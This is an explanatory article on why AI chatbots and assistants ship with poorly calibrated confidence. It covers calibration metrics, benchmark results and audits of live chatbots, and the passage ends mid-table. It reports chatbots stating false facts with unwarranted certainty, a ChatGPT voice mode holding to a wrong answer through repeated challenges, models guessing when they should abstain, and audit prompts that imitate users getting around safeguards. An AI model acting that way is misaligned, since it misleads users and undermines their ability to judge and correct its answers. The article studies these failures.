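# Why AI products ship with poorly calibrated confidence

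## What calibrated confidence means in an AI product

Chatbots, coding agents and other products built on large language models (systems trained to predict text) convey some degree of confidence with each answer. A product is well calibrated when that confidence matches how often its answers are right. Many released products are poorly calibrated. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for the Washington Post in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, requesting guides for addresses in every US county. For an address in Wyoming, Anthropic's chatbot Claude began its answer with "Here's what I can confirm" and gave the Senate race as Curt Meier against Ana Cordova. In fact, Meier was running for reelection as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. A reader would naturally take the opening phrase to mean that the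 names were reliable.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a system is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so one confident error does not prove that a system is poorly calibrated. A system that is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten.

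A system can be well calibrated without helping its user decide which answers to check. If it attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the constant 70% system scores 0.5, no better than chance. A system can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Adding the same amount to every confidence value in a calibrated system ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same.

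Abstention means declining to answer because of uncertainty, for example by saying "I don't know". Refusing on policy grounds is different, although test results can mix the two. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of well-known texts, and most of those refusals had to do with copyright. Abstention reduces errors, but it also reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. The voter guides show this trade-off. The chatbots named no congressional district 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts only because they usually gave none.

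### Scoring confidence

Let $p_i$ be the confidence attached to answer $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over $n$ answers, mean overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, and a negative value means underconfidence:

$$\text{Mean overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

The Brier score squares each difference before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. Lower is better:

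$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For expected calibration error (ECE), the analyst sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers $n_m$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. Mean overconfidence is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. All the answers fall in one bin, so ECE is also 0.20. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100 = 0.25. If the chatbot had stated 70% confidence for every answer, the score would have been (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49)/100 = 0.21.

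No other constant does better than 70%. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, stating $p$ earns an expected Brier score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

and the last term vanishes only when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting its true probability. In the example the penalty for overconfidence is 0.20² = 0.04, exactly the difference between 0.25 and 0.21.

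Discrimination can reduce the remaining 0.21, which honest relabeling cannot remove. Suppose the chatbot gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, with 45 right, and the other 50 at 50%, with 25 right. Accuracy is still 70% and ECE is zero, but the Brier score drops to 0.17, AUROC rises to about 0.74, and the user knows which half to check.

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. Mean overconfidence can be zero when a system is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because the errors cancel out. ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins, its estimates are biased, and a system can bring it to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score is harder to game this way, but it also depends on how difficult the questions are. A system that guesses blindly among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, while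 a chatbot that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence scores 0.21, which is worse because lower scores are better.

### Where a product carries confidence

In an AI product, the value of $p_i$ in the formulas could come from the model's internal probabilities, its stated confidence, the tone of its prose or the signals in the surrounding interface.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and selecting one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read the token probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to one. For a longer answer, they multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. The result is the probability of that exact wording, which only indirectly indicates whether the claim is true. Users do not see these figures, and vendors of commercial models often withhold them from outside developers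 too. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into another difficulty in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when models wrote out their reasoning. Once the reasoning contains the words "the answer should be: C", the probability of a final C largely reflects that sentence.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its output, such as "I am 80% sure". Researchers can request it from any model, closed or open, so it is the common choice for testing commercial products. It varies with the phrasing of the request and is coarse. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict lifespans, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% of those from models that reason at length before answering.

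Everyday answers often don't state confidence as a number, so the reader has to judge it from the tone. Hedges such as "I think" or "probably" lower the apparent confidence, by an amount that depends on the reader. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 560 model-written answers in seven languages and had native speakers mark the lowest and highest confidence each one conveyed. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, and Japanese speakers read the most confident wordings as less certain than speakers of the other six languages did. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but assign them inflated values. Models also rarely hedge, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*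 (2026), because their answers lean toward helpfulness and decisiveness.

An AI product's tone can stay the same even when a user corrects it. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four, and kept to that count through repeated challenges. The voice mode had identified its underlying model as GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee later explained that an older model had produced the answers. Calibration figures for a company's best model may therefore not describe the product a person is using.

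Interface signals are the labels, percentages, source links and disclaimers that designers put around an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed mock-ups to eight chatbot users, who interpreted a confidence percentage in several incompatible ways. Some took it as the chance that the response was correct, others as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that rested on the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked. A label of 85% could be calibrated under one of these interpretations and badly off under the rest. A standing disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" accompanies good and bad answers alike, so it has no discrimination. In the voter guides, such warnings often appeared below hundreds of words of partly wrong detail.

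Good calibration in one of these places does not carry over to the others. Terranova and colleagues put 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language to several models and found token probabilities best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated samples, then hedges, then stated numbers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared signals on identical answers and found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability. For the small model Gemma-3-4B, ECE was 0.497 by token probability and 0.783 by stated confidence. Both signals were poorly calibrated, but the one a user could see was much worse. The gap can also depend on the language of the question. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 in African languages, compared with 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were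 about equal.

But this ranking is not settled. An influential 2023 study by Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal does better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless it specifies which confidence signal was tested and how.

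Some of the mismatch seems to arise between a model's internal computation and its wording. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A simple linear readout of them gave a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy. Stated confidence varied along a direction nearly at a right angle to the readout's, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Steering the activations so that stated confidence matched the readout substantially reduced calibration error. At least in those models, the activations contained usable information about accuracy that stated confidence did not reflect.

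### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages, which may affect its confidence differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The usual training penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and this is also a proper scoring rule. That offers one reason why pretrained "base" models are, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report, reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks. Developers then post-train the model to make it helpful, safe and good at tasks. Post-training includes instruction tuning, which uses example requests with suitable responses, and preference training, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In preference training, people rate or compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict those judgments,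 then adjust the language model toward answers the reward model scores highly. If raters like an assured tone, the reward model will tend to score assured answers higher, whether or not they are right.

In a comparison by Terranova and colleagues, the stated numbers and hedges that users see were better calibrated after instruction tuning. Token probabilities and repeated sampling became better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers but worse calibrated, which fits the common claim among researchers that post-training damages calibration.

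### Four proposed explanations

Poor calibration may survive into released products because it is hard to measure, so developers cannot see the fault or tell when they have fixed it. Unstable results for the same model would support this explanation, as would good calibration on checkable questions alongside bad calibration on open-ended ones. Persistent miscalibration on multiple-choice tests, where measurement is easy, would count against it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense are skeptical because most benchmarks already record the data that calibration formulas need. They reviewed nine recent model reports, found no calibration figures in any of them, and blame convention for the omission. They accept that calibration is still difficult to measure for open-ended answers.

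Another explanation is that training and benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model scores higher on average by guessing. If this is the cause, calibration should get worse during post-training and recover when experimenters penalize confident errors more than abstentions. If a base model were as overconfident as its finished version, that would be evidence against this explanation.

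A third possible explanation is that better calibration may take too much computation or leave too many questions unanswered. Evidence for this would include methods that need many samples per answer, or a steep drop in the share of questions answered when error rates are kept tolerable. The explanation would be weaker if companies knew of an easy correction and left it out. In the worked example, relabeling 90% as 70% takes almost no work once someone has measured accuracy on similar questions. Finding out which 30 answers are wrong requires new information, which could plausibly take much more work to get.

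According to the commercial explanation, users and buyers prefer confident answers, so a company whose product expresses doubt loses business. Evidence that people keep choosing a confident product after seeing its errors would support this explanation, as would records of companies weighing candor against sales, while evidence that people abandon products after confident mistakes would weaken it. When Warren and colleagues asked interviewees to imagine a high-confidence label on a wrong answer, one replied, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." This is weak evidence, because people may not do what they predict in an interview.

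These explanations overlap, especially in preference training, where raters' liking for confident answers becomes part of the training signal. A drop in calibration at that stage is consistent with both the incentive explanation and the commercial one. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the raters rewarded.

Underconfidence is also miscalibration. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Brier score of the 15 models in *Confidence Bench*, yet its stated confidence was below its accuracy in all four categories of question. When Michael and colleagues had models predict a lifespan to within 20 years, an easy task, the models stated 80.5% confidence on average, against a true probability of 92.0%. Rewards for guessing and a market for assurance could explain overconfidence, but on their own they don't explain underconfidence. Confidence that changes too little with difficulty will be too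 high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

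## Benchmark tests of released models and audits of deployed assistants

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a lifespan test, to measure how closely a model's confidence follows the difficulty of a question. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and states the probability that the prediction will fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare it with the model's stated probability. Narrowing the range makes the question harder without changing anything else about it.

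With the narrowest range, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was only 9.6%. From that range to the easy 20-year one, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46, a little more than half as much.

Some models adjusted their confidence much better than others. Five of the eleven models in the study were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other six were ordinary chat models. The two groups predicted lifespans about equally well, scoring 54.2% and 52.8% on average against a ceiling of 56.8%, but average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Michael and colleagues also calculated how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A value near 0 means that confidence falls in step with the chance of being right, and a value near 1 means that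 it hardly responds. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053, while Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, which implies that Haiku's confidence stayed close to its average of 80% however narrow the range.

The study also used five existing question sets, covering general knowledge, science, logic puzzles, reading comprehension and the detection of made-up answers. Overall, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but that nine-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right. On science questions and SAT reading passages, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

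Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is statistical. A noisy estimate of the chance of being right varies less with difficulty than accuracy does, so the pattern can arise without any reward for guessing or demand for assurance. Noise can't explain all of it, though, because the reasoning models answered the same questions and largely avoided the error.

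### Comparisons with people

A poorly calibrated chatbot could still be no worse than the person it advises if people are poorly calibrated too. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University study that compared the two. Trent Cash and colleagues had people and four chatbots answer trivia questions, predict the results of football games and the Academy Awards, and identify hand-drawn sketches. Both groups estimated how well they would do before each task and how well they had done afterwards.

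People and chatbots had similar success rates, and both overestimated beforehand how well they would do. Only the people corrected their estimates afterwards. Cash gives the example of someone who expected 18 right answers, got 15, and would typically guess 16 afterwards. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated its score at 14.4.

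These estimates were of a total score, so they test whether a model can judge its performance over a whole session. A model could fail at that and still attach sensible confidence to each answer. The researchers also chose tasks likely to expose the weakness. Danny Oppenheimer, a co-author, said that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence. But the team collected data over two years as the companies updated their chatbots, so the result doesn't depend on a single version.

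*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence answer by answer. The researchers generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and recruited people online to answer a subset. The people were right 66% of the time and estimated their accuracy at 70%. The five models overestimated their accuracy by between 20% (OpenAI's o1) and 60% (GPT-3.5). Stated confidence was similar across the models, although their accuracy differed.

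People and models differed most when their confidence was lower. When they were completely sure, people were right only 81% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. People's accuracy fell about half as fast as their confidence, and at a stated 50% they were slightly underconfident. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell about 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence. These models' stated confidence did separate better answers from worse ones, but a user would think an answer given with 80% confidence was much more likely to be right than it was.

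### Confidence Bench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer models than those studies did. Its 200 questions are split evenly among four kinds: physical scenes that the model has to picture, calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer, single words from well-known texts, and facts nobody could know without special access, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The first author wrote every question without help from a language model, and the team kept the set private so that developers could not train on it. Each model answered every question three times. The team asked for a letter and a probability, and explained in the prompt that 25 means a random guess among the four options.

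One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows results for the volunteer, the three best models and the five worst. The last column is the Brier score each would have earned by giving their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, calculated here as $a(1-a)$ for accuracy $a$.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its overall accuracy |
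|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
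| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The bottom five models scored worse than calibrated blind guessing (0.1875), but the last column is a fairer comparison. By that standard, the confidence of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried some useful information, while that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 carried almost none beyond their average accuracy. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have by giving every answer the same confidence. Its confidence was nearly always either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether the answer was right.

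At the top of the table, the volunteer gained more from varying confidence than any model did. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the volunteer's Brier score mostly by getting more answers right. One person is too small a sample to represent people in general, and with 200 questions, the models' scores also contain some random error. The top two scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, so their order is not meaningful.

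More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, while its 0.121 at high effort differed from the standard score by no more than the variation between runs. But AbstentionBench, a test built on unanswerable questions, found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. In *Confidence Bench*, larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models did not always do better. Flash-Lite, a small model of the kind that developers often choose for speed and low price, did poorly even though it was among Google's newest at the time.

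The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They tended to state 25% confidence, as the prompt had suggested for a guess, but were right more often than that. The volunteer was right on 28% of these questions. The models' stated doubt was appropriate, but they may have taken the number from the prompt rather than estimated it themselves.

By December 2026 the companies had replaced the models at the top of this table. Anthropic's general flagship was Claude Fable 5.2, Google's was in the Gemini 4 family, and OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Launch figures for such models usually measure accuracy. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, gives a score of 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. That score doesn't show how sure the model was about the quarter it got wrong, which a user would also want to know. The nine model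 reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed also lacked this information.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in newer models

The most detailed figures for the newest models measure what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, their employer, the testing company Artificial Analysis, removed questions that had become too easy.

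Let $a$ be the share of questions a model gets right and $w$ the share it gets wrong. The rest are partial answers and abstentions. The benchmark's two main measures are

$$\text{Net score} = 100\,(a-w), \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{1-a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong, which can be far lower. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the leaderboard for the updated test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and accuracy of 79%. About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong and about 9% were partial or missing, so its hallucination rate was roughly 12/21, or 57%.

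A perfectly calibrated model could have produced a rate of 57%, so the rate alone doesn't establish overconfidence. A right answer adds one point to the net score and a wrong one subtracts one, so answering with probability $q$ of being right earns $2q-1$ on average, which is positive whenever $q$ exceeds one half. To maximize its score, a perfectly calibrated model would answer every question on which its confidence was above 50%, and some of those answers would be wrong. Of Fable 5.2's answers that were graded either right or wrong, about 87% were right. If the model presented all of them as certain, it was overconfident, but if its confidence on them averaged 87%, that average was correct. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't record stated confidence.

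A low rate can also be misleading. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). A model that small presumably knows few of the answers and reaches 8% by abstaining on most of the rest. Abstaining when it doesn't know is desirable in a factual assistant, but users would get very few answers.

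At least on models' willingness to abstain, the record is more mixed than the worsening trend the press often describes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, for example, grants that tools may be hallucinating less but describes their wrong answers as "cloaked in polished, hyper-confident language".

Google's models improved the most. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, the same as its two predecessors. Its successor's rate was 38 points lower, at about 50%, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 4's 4% rate comes from the updated question set, so it isn't strictly comparable, but removing easy questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

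When GPT-5.1 lacked the answer in late 2025, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining 81% of the time. The rate rose to 92% with the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that it then fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, while accuracy rose by four points. The change shows that a company can sometimes remove a large share of wrong answers without losing right ones, which weakens the view that useful abstention always reduces the number of correct answers. However, Astra is a stronger model overall, so its gain in accuracy may have offset some correct answers lost to abstention.

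Some of Anthropic's models have moved the other way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* notes that Opus 5 answered more often than its predecessor when it was uncertain. Figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) show the effect of such a change in Claude Fable 5.1, which got 67.2% of questions right, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions the model didn't get right gives wrong answers on about 22.0% of questions for Fable 5 and 23.8% for Fable 5.1. Right and wrong answers both increased by 1.8 points, so the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) didn't change, although a test that counted only right answers would have rated Fable 5.1 higher.

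The best net scores have nonetheless risen a lot. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark that November, the leading models scored just above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the leader scored 67 on a harder set. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the rise, since models score almost the same on public and private questions. Most of the leaders' improvement seems to come from knowing more, because the first leader, Claude Opus 4.1, had an accuracy of 36% and so could have scored at most 36 even with no wrong answers.

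These results also show why a good score for stated confidence is not enough to conclude that a model behaves well when nobody asks how confident it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared first place in *Confidence Bench*. On the original AA-Omniscience, its accuracy was 55% on an early-2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis and its hallucination rate was about 50%, which together imply wrong answers to more than a fifth of all questions. The two tests use different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits a model that can report its doubt when asked for a number and often answers anyway when not asked.

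AA-Omniscience is now one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At least one general ranking therefore penalizes wrong answers, which gives developers who care about their rank some reason to let models abstain.

### Audits of live assistants

Benchmark researchers usually test models through the developer's paid API, as *Confidence Bench* did. Auditors test the product people use, including its web search, hidden instructions and house style. They rarely see a probability, so they judge whether the assistant states something false, corrects it or declines to answer.

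NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has run the longest series of such audits. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard takes ten false claims that are spreading online and writes three prompts for each. One is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates a malicious user trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Auditors record whether the chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer, and NewsGuard counts both repeating the claim and not answering as failures.

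NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's report on June 2025, covering eleven chatbots, falls between the two.

| Audit | False claim repeated | No answer | Claim debunked | False share of answers given |
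|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The headline is accurate, but the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. The chatbots' failure rate, which NewsGuard defines to include non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse therefore depends on how much more harmful a false answer is than no answer.

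The last column matters more for calibration. If the chatbots had previously declined at random, answering everything would have left the false share of their answers at 26%, but it rose to 35%. Non-responses fell by 31 points, while false claims rose by 17 and debunks by 14. The newly answered prompts therefore seem to have gone wrong slightly more often than not, as one would expect if the chatbots had been declining the cases they were least equipped to handle. This reading ignores changes in both the models and the false claims tested. Some of the earlier non-responses were also probably policy refusals rather than abstentions.

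NewsGuard attributes the shift to web search. Once chatbots could look up current events, they stopped declining questions about them, but they were also exposed to whatever had been published on the subject. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the pro-Russian Pravda Network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. A model that treats repetition as evidence would grow more confident in such a claim as more copies appeared. Search can therefore damage calibration on subjects that propagandists have targeted, even though it can improve calibration on questions such as the population of London.

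Averages hide large differences between products. The Decoder reports false-claim rates for August 2025 ranging from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's chatbot, with Gemini at 16.67% and ChatGPT at 40%. Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, three for each of ten claims, so a single answer changes its rate by more than three points. Claude gave three false answers and Inflection's chatbot gave seventeen. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, but smaller ones may be. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, but a year later it repeated nearly half of them.

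NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, a lower rate than in August 2025 and about the same as in June 2025. Each audit uses ten new claims, so some of the change may reflect which rumors were circulating that month.

Critics can fairly object that most users don't write malicious prompts. NewsGuard replies that a test should include such prompts because some users do have an agenda or want to produce propaganda. That is a good reason to keep the prompts in a safety audit, but including them makes the overall rate a poor estimate of how often an ordinary person receives a false answer. The rate also combines overconfidence with compliance, since a chatbot that writes a false article on request may have low confidence in the claim.

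An earlier NewsGuard audit of Russian disinformation comes closer to measuring expressed confidence, because it counted false answers with and without a warning separately. *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, lists 144 refusals and 245 debunks among 570 responses from ten chatbots. The remaining 181 responses repeated the false narrative, and only 29 of those included a disclaimer, so about five in six false answers carried no warning.

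Tests that use ordinary news questions rather than hostile prompts point to the same problem. A BBC study that Bittel cites found "significant issues" in more than half of chatbots' answers about the news, including factual errors, wrongly attributed sources and missing context. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes another test, already more than a year old, in which ChatGPT's search tool was the only one to answer all 200 queries. It got 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong. A tool that answers everything at that level of accuracy doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate in the test, at 37%.

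The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact used less extreme questions for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and asylum support. The grading criteria included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and recognized that its information might be out of date. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions.

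In most of the failures Full Fact found, chatbots left out a needed caveat. They presented outdated policies and figures as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. These omissions made partly true statements sound more certain and more general than they were. A multiple-choice benchmark can't detect this fault because the test writer has already settled the date, the place and the exact meaning of the question.

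Daily repetition also reveals contradictions that a single test, or a user who asks only once, would miss. If a chatbot gives one answer on Sunday and a contradictory one on Monday, at least one is wrong, and a tone of certainty on both days is unjustified whichever it is.

Chatbots can still compare well with search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), another project with NewsGuard, tested both. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge a false narrative in any way, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, which is more impressive because a search page could pass with one accurate link among several false ones. Failure rates don't measure calibration, however. A search page leaves the reader to choose among sources, while a chatbot gives a single answer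 in a single tone, so its errors may be harder to notice even if they are rarer.

An audit's error rate cannot be read as a calibration error, because of how auditors choose their questions. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and 900 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. An auditor interested in difficult or disputed topics might pick 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 60 of the right ones. The audit would find an error rate of 50% at 90% confidence, making a calibrated product look badly overconfident. A high error rate on contentious claims is strong evidence that a product is unreliable on those claims, but weaker evidence about its calibration overall. Measuring overall calibration would require a sample of the questions people actually ask.

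The premise that released products are poorly calibrated is therefore too broad. Good reasoning models are fairly well calibrated when a researcher asks them to state their confidence as a number on a short question with one right answer, and models are often underconfident on easy questions. The premise is better supported for weaker models and for hard questions. It also has support in everyday replies about disputed or changing facts, where auditors keep finding false statements with no warning. The evidence does not settle whether the flagship models of late 2026 are poorly calibrated, because counts of wrong answers and abstentions do not show how confident those answers sounded.

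## Statistical limits on estimating calibration

Calibration is harder to estimate than accuracy, even when a tester can mark every answer right or wrong. Accuracy is a single proportion, so if a chatbot gets 150 of 200 answers right, all 200 contribute to the 75% estimate. Its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about three percentage points, and chance is about as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. To measure calibration, the tester compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, which divides the same 200 answers among many comparisons. Expected calibration error (ECE) also ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance deviations add up instead of canceling out.

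Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, estimated the smallest differences between models that can be detected using MMLU, a widely used test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The smallest detectable difference is about 0.006 for accuracy and 0.028 for calibration error, which is 4.7 times as large. This ratio is only a rough guide because Wang's formula for the calibration figure leaves out an unknown constant.

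### How bins change the result

ECE depends on both the number of bins and where they are placed. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right. It is underconfident by ten points at 60% and overconfident by ten points at 90%. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 75% separates the two sets of answers and gives an ECE of 0.10. Splitting it at 95% instead leaves them together, so ECE is still zero.

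Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can make calibration error look smaller than it is but never larger, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. For any set of bins, they could construct a case in which the measured error was zero and the true error was at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and found that its measured error rose as they added bins. With the usual 15 bins, the measured error was about 0.02, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice that.

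Equal-width bins have another weakness when a model usually reports high confidence. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that the confidence of neural networks clusters near 100%, so one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins typically contribute most of the ECE, while the rest contain few answers.

### Why small bins push the estimate upward

Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each. Take a perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 answers, spread evenly over ten bins centered on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each bin has 20 answers. In a bin with confidence $p$, the measured accuracy varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/20}$. For a normal curve, the average absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. That gives these average gaps from chance alone:

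| Confidence in the bin | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 0.039 |
| 15% or 85% | 0.064 |
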